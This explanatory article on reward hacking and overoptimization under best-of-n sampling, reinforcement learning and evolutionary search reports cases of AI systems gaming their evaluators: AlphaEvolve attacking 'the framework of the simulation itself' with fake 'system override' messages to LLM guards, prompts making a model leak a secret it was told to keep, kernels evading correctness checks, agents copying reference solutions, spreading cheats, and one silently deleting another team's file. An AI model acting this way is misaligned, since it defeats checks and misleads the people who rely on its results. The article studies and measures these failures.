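Sessa and colleagues trained models on a news summarization task. Those trained towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off, starting with the smallest n, while those trained in repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept improving. The curves plot the reward model's score, so they can't show whether true quality rose with it. They conjecture that rewarding percentiles makes the reward model harder to exploit, but they didn't test this.

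In practice, distillation does not fully reproduce the effect of best-of-n. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that their distilled model came closer to best-of-n than the other trained models did, but best-of-n was the most effective. Small shortfalls compound over many rounds. If each round of best-of-4 has only the effect of best-of-3, ten rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of about 59,000 samples instead of about a million.

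Generalization can change the result even more. Forty answers to a prompt will almost never include a one-in-a-million text, so the model can learn about such texts only through features they share with the winners it was trained on. An exploit that shares no features with those winners may never become common. But if winners often cite studies, the model may learn to cite studies everywhere, and made-up citations could become far more than four times as common after one round. Selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, but training on the winners has no such limit.

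*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that OpenAI accidentally created a loop of this kind. The company built a reward model to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers that didn't. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used some of their outputs to fine-tune new models, so several versions of ChatGPT learned to do the same.

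### Evolutionary program search

Selected candidates can influence the next round without retraining the model. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes variations on existing programs, and an evaluator runs and scores each one. The better-scoring programs then go into the prompt for the next variations.

The model's weights stay the same, but the prompt changes, which changes the kind of program the model is likely to write. A program that the model would almost never write from scratch may be a small edit away from the current best one. After hundreds of rounds, a program's probability under the original prompt is a poor predictor of whether it will appear.

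Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems. It matched the best known solution on most of them and improved on it in several. The evolved programs were usually search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best mathematical object found so far, and could test millions of candidates. The language model doesn't write these candidates, so its probabilities don't limit how strange they can be.

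This is an advantage when the score measures exactly what mathematicians want. Earlier researchers suspected that 112 points could fit on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle, but months of attempts had reached only 110. With some hints about symmetry, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 112 in a few days, and a simple program can check it. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano estimates that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the project's results.

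The search can also score well without achieving the researchers' wider aim. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers wanted a program that worked for grids of every size, but they scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. The search found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but one that the researchers tested on all sizes performed unevenly on the others.

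### Exploited evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it should hold everywhere. Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, describes another in a blog post copied at neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a polygon in which each vertex is equidistant from four other vertices, and the verifier at first accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A polygon whose points nearly coincide can pass such a check, because the differences between its tiny distances fall within the tolerance.

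Two of the paper's experiments used cheap language models as part of the evaluator. In one, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask simple questions of a model that had been given the function. The model was instructed not to reveal it, but certain phrasings made the model repeat the formula. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could trigger this leak. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the model's answers to "yes" or "no", but the answers were still often wrong.

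The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors and three guards, one who always lies, one who always tells the truth and one who does either depending on the question. The best door hides $110. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time in theory, but the strategy earned $83 on average because the language models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then wrote that it would attack "the framework of the simulation itself". Later versions of the strategy told the guards that a system error or override required them to answer truthfully, and earnings rose to $103 and then to $110.

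This seems much closer to adversarial Goodhart than a lucky accident is. The candidate generator had learned to produce proposals that targeted the evaluator's weaknesses, so the rate of such exploits in the first round would have been a poor guide to later rounds.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the claimed speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user spotted the exploit by examining some of the kernels.

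*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists similar tricks on the lab's own kernel benchmark. Some kernels do nothing and pass because the evaluator reads memory that already holds the right output. Other programs contain a real kernel but never call it.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a case in which the first clue to an exploit was that the company's coding model suddenly scored much higher on one benchmark but not on others. The model had been finding reference solutions in the version history that came with each task. Poolside removed the history, then read samples of the model's work and found further exploits, some of which no change to the benchmark could fix.

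Reading the records can also show how common an exploit is. Rogero cites a June 2026 analysis by the software company Cursor, which used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

A stricter check on the final winner also helps. For one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84, then proved it was at least 1.81. But such a check can only reject a false winner. If the search spent most of its rounds refining an exploit, there may be no good candidate to replace it.

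### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Reinforcement learning also repeats the cycle of sampling and scoring, but in many small updates. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely. Gao and colleagues ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against the same kind of proxy and gold reward models that they used for best-of-n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the gold score:

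$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance. The divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. The formula can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same gain or loss in quality, because each PPO update starts from the policy that the last update produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, while for best-of-n it grows only as log n.

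Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first, but its gold score then peaked higher. This suggests that the amount of overoptimization depends more on how far the proxy score has risen than on which method raised it. The evidence comes from one family of models and mostly default PPO settings, so the finding may not hold generally.

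In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a penalty for KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty made the gold score stop changing earlier, much as stopping the training early would have done. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. (With heavy-tailed scores, as Kwa and colleagues proved, a penalty can fail altogether.)

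### Why KL divergence can't compare methods

KL divergence counts every change in the distribution of answers, including changes unrelated to the score. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good synonyms at 20 places in an answer, picking each with probability one half. If training fixes all 20 choices, the model's KL divergence from the original is 20 × log 2, or 13.9 nats, with no change in quality. Best-of-n would need about 2.8 million samples to reach the same divergence, all of which would come from selection by score.

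A dangerous change can also produce a very small divergence, as in the heavy-tailed examples. If training makes a one-in-a-billion disaster a million times as likely and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 0.013 nats. Best-of-2 produces a divergence 15 times as large but can at most double the risk. A small divergence therefore gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a small n does.

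KL divergence still works well within a single method, where Gao and colleagues found smooth, predictable trends. For comparisons between methods, they suggest the proxy score as another possible measure, since both methods optimize it. That works only if both methods use the same scorer, because different reward models may have quite different scales.

### Sampling from a model after reinforcement learning

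Reinforcement learning can improve a model's results with one sample but worsen them with many. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on competitive programming problems, using the fraction of tests each program passed as the reward.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before → after | pass@128, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 21.1% → 25.7% | 54.1% → 51.6% |
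| LiveCodeBench | 21.1% → 26.8% | 51.0% → 49.3% |

The trained model wrote less varied programs and almost never produced some correct solutions that had already been rare before training. The losses at 128 samples are small, but Bagirov and colleagues cite earlier work by Yue and colleagues that found the same reversal in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both changes can happen at once. Before training, the model solves the easy problem 50% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easy one 80% of the time and the hard one 0.05% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 40%, while average pass@128 falls from 96% to 53%.

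One remedy is to train the model for the best answer among several samples, since that is the answer selection will later use. Bagirov and colleagues sample a pool of answers to each problem, consider every group of k, and credit each answer with the best score in each group it belongs to. On a problem that the model often solves, nearly every group contains a success, so all the answers get similar credit and training changes the model little. Rare successes on hard problems therefore have more influence. The method raised the average best score among k samples by up to 3.7 percentage points over competing training methods.

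Training and later selection can also combine to apply more pressure than either alone. Training a model with a reward model to the equivalent of best-of-1,000, then using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, has the same effect as best-of-16,000. A value of n that was safe for the base policy may therefore be too large for the trained one. In the example with the worthless top 5%, one perfect round of best-of-4 already reaches the peak average quality of 0.62, and choosing the best of two answers from the trained model lowers it to 0.56.

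### When a perfect scorer trains slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a scorer that ranks every pair of answers correctly is the best possible scorer for it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same scorer can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, which also uses the size of the differences between scores.

Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. One scorer gives them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, which ranks them correctly. Another gives them 0.1, 0 and 1, which swaps the two worse answers. Best-of-n does at least as well with the accurate scorer. But standard reinforcement learning barely distinguishes between scores of 0.500 and 0.502, so the less accurate scorer moves the model towards the best answer much faster.

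Razin and colleagues measure this by the variance of the scores over the model's own answers. They prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to a thousandth of its value makes this minimum time ten times as long.

To test the theory, they used an existing reward model as the measure of true quality and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several scorers. One scorer kept the exact order of the true scores but squeezed them closer together. Training with it raised true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate scorers whose scores varied more, even though the less accurate scorers ordered only 59% to 66% of the model's own answer pairs correctly. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the inaccurate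 scorers worked better than training on the true scores.

The advantage may not last. With longer training on an inaccurate scorer, true quality levels off sooner and may start to fall. The best scorer also depends on the model being trained, because the same scorer can give widely different scores to one model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's.

Part of this problem comes from training on raw scores. J-BOND uses only how the scores rank the answers, so squeezing the scores together would not slow it down, but it would still inherit every mistake in the ranking.

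## Why sampled outputs stay fluent and unrestricted optimization produces gibberish

Best-of-n stays close to the base policy because that policy writes every candidate unaided. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can end up much further away. Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n "searches very locally around the initial policy". If the base policy practically never writes a text, that text won't be in the pool, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

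Suppose a string of nonsense would get a perfect score, and the base policy writes it with probability $e^{-200}$, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The chance that n samples include it is at most n times that probability. A computer that had drawn a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10²⁶ samples, and the chance that they included the string would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

However, nonsense can appear in the pool even if each nonsense string is very improbable. If the tokens of a good 200-token answer have an average surprisal of 1 nat, that answer also has probability $e^{-200}$, and nobody will ever draw it. Good answers fill the pool because there are so many of them that their probabilities add up to nearly 1. Likewise, the chance of drawing high-scoring nonsense depends on the total probability of all such strings. If there were $e^{150}$ of them (about 10⁶⁵), each with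 probability $e^{-200}$, their total would be $e^{-50}$, which is still far too small for one to turn up in any practical pool. If their total were one in a million, a pool of a million samples would probably contain at least one.

This is what people mean when they say that best-of-n stays within the support of the base policy. Strictly, the support is every text with non-zero probability, which for a language model is every text. In practice, people use the term for the texts that turn up in a feasible number of samples.

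### Fluency comes from the base policy

Sampling doesn't guarantee fluent text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that text sampled directly from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was often incoherent. The researchers attributed this to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable at a given position but together have a noticeable share of the probability. If that share is 2% at every position, a 200-token passage avoids the tail only about 1.8% of the time. A strange token also makes the next tokens harder to predict well, because it becomes part of their context.

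Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. The set usually contains between one and about a thousand tokens, depending on the position. A text that needs an excluded token at any position has a probability of exactly zero, so no number of samples can produce it. This also rules out good answers that need an unusual word at some point.

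### Optimizing the scorer directly

A program that searches for high-scoring text without sampling from a language model has no such limit. Kwa and colleagues used one to search for text that the reward model Starling would score highly. It repeatedly replaces tokens in a string, using Starling's gradients to find replacements that are likely to raise the score. In about eight hours on one GPU, it found the string with probability $e^{-1340}$, or about 10⁻⁵⁸², under Llama.

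The string had at most 133 tokens, so its average surprisal under Llama was at least 10 nats per token. If 32,000 tokens were equally likely at every position, the average would be 10.4, so Llama found the winning string about as improbable as randomly chosen tokens. The string's score was only moderately high, so this experiment is better evidence that direct search produces text that isn't fluent than that it finds very high scores.

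Reinforcement learning with little constraint starts from fluent text and drifts away from it. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

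Some published summaries came from a model with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point. One Reddit user had written that they were 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with a string of question marks, a complaint about long-term fitness and some swearing. Summaries of quite different posts reused the same misspelled phrases, and several ended with pleas for help. They still gave the rough gist of the post, so they weren't random noise. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach the same divergence.

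Larger reward models are vulnerable too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write bad answers that differed from the reward model's training data but still got high scores. It reliably found such answers for Nemotron's 340-billion-parameter reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) extends the study of such attacks to meaningless text.

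Language models acting as judges or simulated characters can be exploited in fluent English. In the guard puzzle described earlier, AlphaEvolve's winning strategies were readable announcements of a system override, written by a language model. The form an exploit takes therefore depends partly on what generates the candidates. A language model usually produces plausible-looking messages, while a program that swaps tokens isn't constrained to keep sentences readable.

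### Why the scores mean little there

Reward models learn from comparisons between texts that a person or model wrote. Nearly all of these texts are fluent, so the comparisons contain almost no information about how to score nonsense.

A toy reward model shows the problem. Suppose it scores an answer by

$$r = 2\times\text{detail} + w\times\text{grammar}$$

where grammar is 1 for a grammatical answer and 0 for word salad. Training depends only on the gap between two scores. If both answers are grammatical, w cancels out of the gap, so w = 5 and w = −5 fit the data equally well. With w = −5, the reward model would rank grammatical answers just as well as before and would add 5 points for word salad. Real reward models start from pretrained language models, which probably makes such a perverse setting less likely, but the comparisons themselves don't rule it out.

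The number of possible strings makes this worse. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁹⁹ strings of 133 tokens. If the scorer overrated only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them, there would still be about 10⁴⁹⁹ overrated strings, and a search needs to find only one. A search can therefore exploit a scorer that rates almost all nonsense correctly.

Scorers start to lose accuracy well before the text turns into nonsense. Stiennon and colleagues say their reward model was trained on only "a relatively narrow distribution of summaries". On ordinary pairs of summaries, their reward models agreed with labellers up to 71% of the time. On pairs written by a model trained with human feedback, the 6.7B reward model agreed 62% of the time and the 1.3B one 57%. Some of that drop may be harmless, because two good summaries are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

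This is one reason developers penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the model receives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. They give two purposes for it. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Take the string that Kwa and colleagues found. A policy that always wrote it would gain about 1.9 points of score and pay 1,340β, so the penalty makes this a bad trade unless β is below about 0.0014. Best-of-n needs no penalty term to achieve something similar, because it can multiply a text's probability by at most n.

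Another approach is to add the bad examples to the reward model's training data. Bukharin and colleagues did this with answers their attacking model had found. The retrained reward models were more robust, and reinforcement learning against them was more stable. Retraining corrects the errors that the attack exposed, though a different attack may expose others.

### The most probable text is often a bad one

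The highest-scoring text can be strange even when the score is the language model's own probability. Research on machine translation found that the most probable output is often not fluent, ordinary text.

Translation systems usually look for a probable translation with beam search, which ranks partial translations by their probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe, so people had assumed that nobody could check how close beam search came to the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a way to check. Each added token can only lower a translation's probability, so a search can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one so far, without missing the most probable translation.

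They ran this exact search on 2,169 sentences from a standard English-to-German translation test set. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one.

| Search method | BLEU | Length, relative to the human translation | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
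| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The empty translation was the most probable one for more than half of the sentences, and for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. The system translated well only because its search kept failing to find the most probable translation. With a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

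A search for the most probable translation can return an empty one, mostly because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token of a good 20-token translation has probability 0.7, the whole translation has probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives stopping immediately a probability of 0.001, the empty translation is more probable than any single good one, even though there may be thousands of good ones and sampling produces the empty one only about once in 1,000 tries.

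In that example, sampling protects the user from the empty translation only while n is small. If best-of-n ranked translations by their probability, it would return the empty one about 10% of the time with 100 samples and 95% with 3,000. Choosing only among sampled outputs keeps out long strings of nonsense, but an empty answer is short enough to be sampled.

Wider beams show the same decline more gradually. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that BLEU for a similar system peaked at a beam width of 10, and that translations became too short at wider beams. Stahlberg and Byrne tried forbidding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, but many of the new highest-scoring translations were only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Dividing the score by length corrected the lengths. On the sentences they tested this way, exact search reached a BLEU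 of 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search had reached without the correction.

In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university endlessly. With a width of 64 or more, it returned no text. They found that every repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable, which makes loops hard to escape. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces much of the problem to repetition in the training data.

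Even under a perfect model of human writing, the most probable text would be unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but there are about 10²⁸ of those sequences. Someone who flips the coin 100 times will therefore probably get close to 60 heads, and will almost certainly not get 100. Human writing similarly mixes predictable words with surprising ones, so a text made entirely of the most predictable words isn't typical of it.

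Probability is also a poor guide to quality among good texts. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries from a model trained with human feedback and used their 6.7B supervised model to compute the probability of each. Labellers preferred the more probable summary only 47% of the time, no better than chance. It was the shorter of the two about 70% of the time.

### Fluent answers can still exploit the scorer

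Sampling from a fluent model avoids gibberish but can still produce answers that are false, padded or flattering. Language models learned from online writing, which contains plenty of all three. Scorers often score padded answers too highly. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

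Capable models also take deliberate shortcuts, a kind of bad output that GPT-2 could not produce. In one analysis that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute counts as cheating any action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task, if the model uses it as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates on the institute's cybersecurity tests, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model.

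Cheats can be common enough to appear in a small sample. If a base policy cheats in one run out of ten, a pool of 64 runs will contain about six cheats on average.

The best current models cheat less often. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 it was 4.1%, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports. If runs are independent and each one has a chance c of cheating, the chance that n runs contain at least one cheat is

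$$1-(1-c)^n$$

| Runs n | c = 0.8% | c = 4.1% | c = 8.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 16 | 12% | 49% | 74% |
| 64 | 40% | 93% | 99.5% |

The rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the chance of at least one cheat in 64 runs could be anywhere from 54% to 99%.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is equally likely to cheat on every task, which is probably wrong. If all the cheating behind the 0.8% came from one scenario, where the agent cheated in 20% of its runs, then 64 runs of that scenario would almost certainly include a cheat, and 64 runs of any other would include none. The chance of seeing a cheat in 64 runs, averaged over the 25 scenarios, would then be 4% instead of 40%. The true figure for a model with this average rate lies somewhere between the two, and someone running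 a particular task needs the rate for that task.

When agents see one another's work, their attempts can stop being independent and cheating can spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Plain best-of-n avoids this by keeping its runs separate, but evolutionary search puts earlier winners into the prompt, so one successful cheat could change every later candidate.

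### Whether selection picks the cheat

A cheat in the pool harms the final answer only if it gets the highest score. The next table shows how the chance that a cheat wins among 64 independent runs depends on where cheats fall in the scorer's ranking.

| Where cheats rank | c = 0.8% | c = 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Below all honest runs | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Same spread as honest runs | 0.8% | 4.1% |
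| Spread evenly over the top half | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Spread evenly over the top tenth | 8% | 41% |
| Above all honest runs | 40% | 93% |

A scorer with no preference either way leaves the rate where it was, at any n. A mild preference, which puts all the cheats somewhere in the top half, only doubles it. Large budgets become dangerous when cheats concentrate near the top of the ranking. (An agent's actions can also do damage while it runs, whether or not anyone selects its answer.)

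Which row applies depends on what the scorer checks. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A scorer that measured only the freed space would probably rank that run near the top, while one that checked whether the deleted files were in use would rank it near the bottom.

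A pass/fail checker gives every run it accepts the same score, but it can still accept runs that cheated. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time. In some runs the model found a published solution online, and in others it read the answer from the test system's own files. Cheating was involved in 37.1% of all passes, so someone who resampled until a run passed would accept a cheat about that often.

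Asking models not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 test that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80% of runs under the original instructions, in 70% when asked not to reward hack, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Kouremetis reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs with a long list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Even at 8.5%, the chance of at least one cheat in a pool of 64 independent runs would be 99.7%.

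## Choosing how many samples to draw

One simple defence is to keep best-of-n but draw fewer samples, so that overrated answers are less likely to enter the pool. Choosing the number is hard because the winner's proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm this for three base policies on GSM8K in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. To find the peak, a developer needs either some true labels or an assumption about the scorer's errors.

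### Solving for the best n

HedgeTune, the method from Khalaf and colleagues, starts from a calibration set: a sample of the base policy's answers, each with a proxy score and a measure of true quality. It converts the scores to percentiles, which gives an estimate of the quality curve Q(u). It then treats n as a continuous number and looks for the point where a small increase in n would leave average quality unchanged:

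$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

A small increase in n makes answers above percentile $e^{-1/n}$ more likely to win and answers below it less likely. At n = 4, this is the 78th percentile. The equation holds at the n where these two effects on quality cancel. In the earlier example where the top 5% of answers are worthless, the solution is n = 3.94. HedgeTune rounds this to 4, which is the true peak.

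The equation also holds at a minimum, so if quality falls at first and recovers later, the solution is the worst n instead of the best. A developer with a labelled pool can avoid this by estimating V(n) for every n up to the size of the pool and choosing the n with the highest estimate.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on a proxy score with deliberate errors. A small Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a reward model's scores for them served as true quality. The proxy score matched true quality except among the top summaries (the top 5% in the mildest version, the top 20% in the worst), where better summaries got lower scores. As n grew, true quality rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the n at which it peaked.

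They also used HedgeTune to tune a softer selection rule, which doesn't always return the top-scoring answer. With errors in only the top 5%, this rule gave about 10% more expected reward than best-of-n at about 50 samples or more. Both methods used the same number of samples in this comparison, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n might have done just as well.

In the second test, the proxies' errors came from training. Khalaf and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true quality and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of that model's preferences. They added 25% label noise to half of the training sets to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

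The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. With some proxies, quality fell from the start, so the best n was 1. With others, quality fell or stayed flat over small and medium budgets and then rose suddenly at large ones. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" and do not explain it. In this case, solving the equation can return the worst n.

### The price of labels

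Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that needing true labels is a main limitation. They suggest getting the labels from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The chosen n is then best only by the standard of the model that provided them.

Large sampling budgets need many labels, because most winners come from the top percentiles and few randomly chosen answers do. When each answer is weighted by its chance of winning, 1,000 labeled answers carry about as much information as 440 labeled winners at n = 4, but only as much as 31 at n = 64.

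Schweisthal and colleagues need only one labelled answer per prompt, such as a record of whether a user accepted the answer they saw. A separate model predicts the quality of a pool of unlabelled answers, which gives a rough estimate of V(n). The labelled answers, each weighted by its density ratio, then correct the prediction. With enough data, the confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are poor.

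They offer two ways to choose n from these estimates. One takes the n with the highest estimated quality. The other takes the n with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample, and uses n = 1 if no bound is above zero. Suppose the estimated improvement is 5 points, give or take 2, at n = 4, and 8 points, give or take 10, at n = 64. The first rule picks 64 and the second picks 4. With enough data, the second rule is very unlikely to pick an n that is worse than a single sample, though it may miss a better n.

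### Testing a cap on held-out questions

Because of the optimizer's curse, the n with the highest measured accuracy tends to look better than it is. Gui and colleagues therefore use half of the prompts to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it.

On the first half, they check whether the four top-scoring answers out of 32 are correct less often than the average answer. If so, they set the cap at whichever of eight budgets, from 1 to 32, gave the highest accuracy on that half. If not, they keep n = 32. They then measure accuracy on the other half and repeat the procedure with the halves swapped.

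Across the 65 pairs of task and reward model in their audit, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always drawing 32 samples. For the six pairs whose top answers were worse than average, all on Python programs, the gains ranged from 3.9 to 17.1 points and averaged 9.2. Four of these six gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the total gain came from reward models whose best budget was a single sample, so the practical advice was to stop using them for this task.

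Ordinary pairwise accuracy would have worked almost as well as a warning. Of the 130 half-tests, nine showed a clear benefit from a cap. When one of those nine was compared with one of the others, the top-four check rated the one that benefited as riskier about 98% of the time. Low pairwise accuracy did so about 97% of the time, a difference well within the noise.

The check can miss a defect that is narrower than the group of answers it examines. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the top four of 32 answers have an average quality of about 0.54, above the overall average of 0.45. The check would keep n = 32, where the selected answer's quality is 0.18, even though n = 4 gives 0.62. Checking only the top two would catch the problem, since their average quality is about 0.33, but a narrower check is noisier. In Gui and colleagues' data, the width made little difference. Using the top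 two flagged one more pair, and using the top eight cleared one of the six.

### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues estimate the stopping point separately for each question, using only the scores. As samples arrive, their program fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. The researchers assume that the distribution with the higher mean represents the scores of correct answers and the other those of incorrect ones. The program then puts the fitted means and spreads into the crossover formula.

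Sampling stops early only if at least 32 samples have arrived, the lower group has the wider spread, and the estimated crossover is no larger than the current sample count. The selector then returns the top-scoring answer so far. With the score distributions reported earlier for RAMO on competition mathematics, a perfect fit would stop sampling at about 40 samples.

The next table gives results for four other reward models with a planned budget of 8,192 samples. It covers only the problems on which Yano and colleagues saw reward hacking.

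| Reward model | Accuracy at n = 32 | At 8,192, no early stopping | At 8,192, with early stopping | Samples saved over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen AI Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping recovered between 29% and 44% of the accuracy lost after n = 32. Across all problems, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for the three Skywork models and raised it by 0.7 points for the fourth model. Its clearest benefit is therefore that it uses fewer samples. Always drawing 32 samples would have done better on the problems in the table but worse overall, because accuracy on most other problems was still rising.

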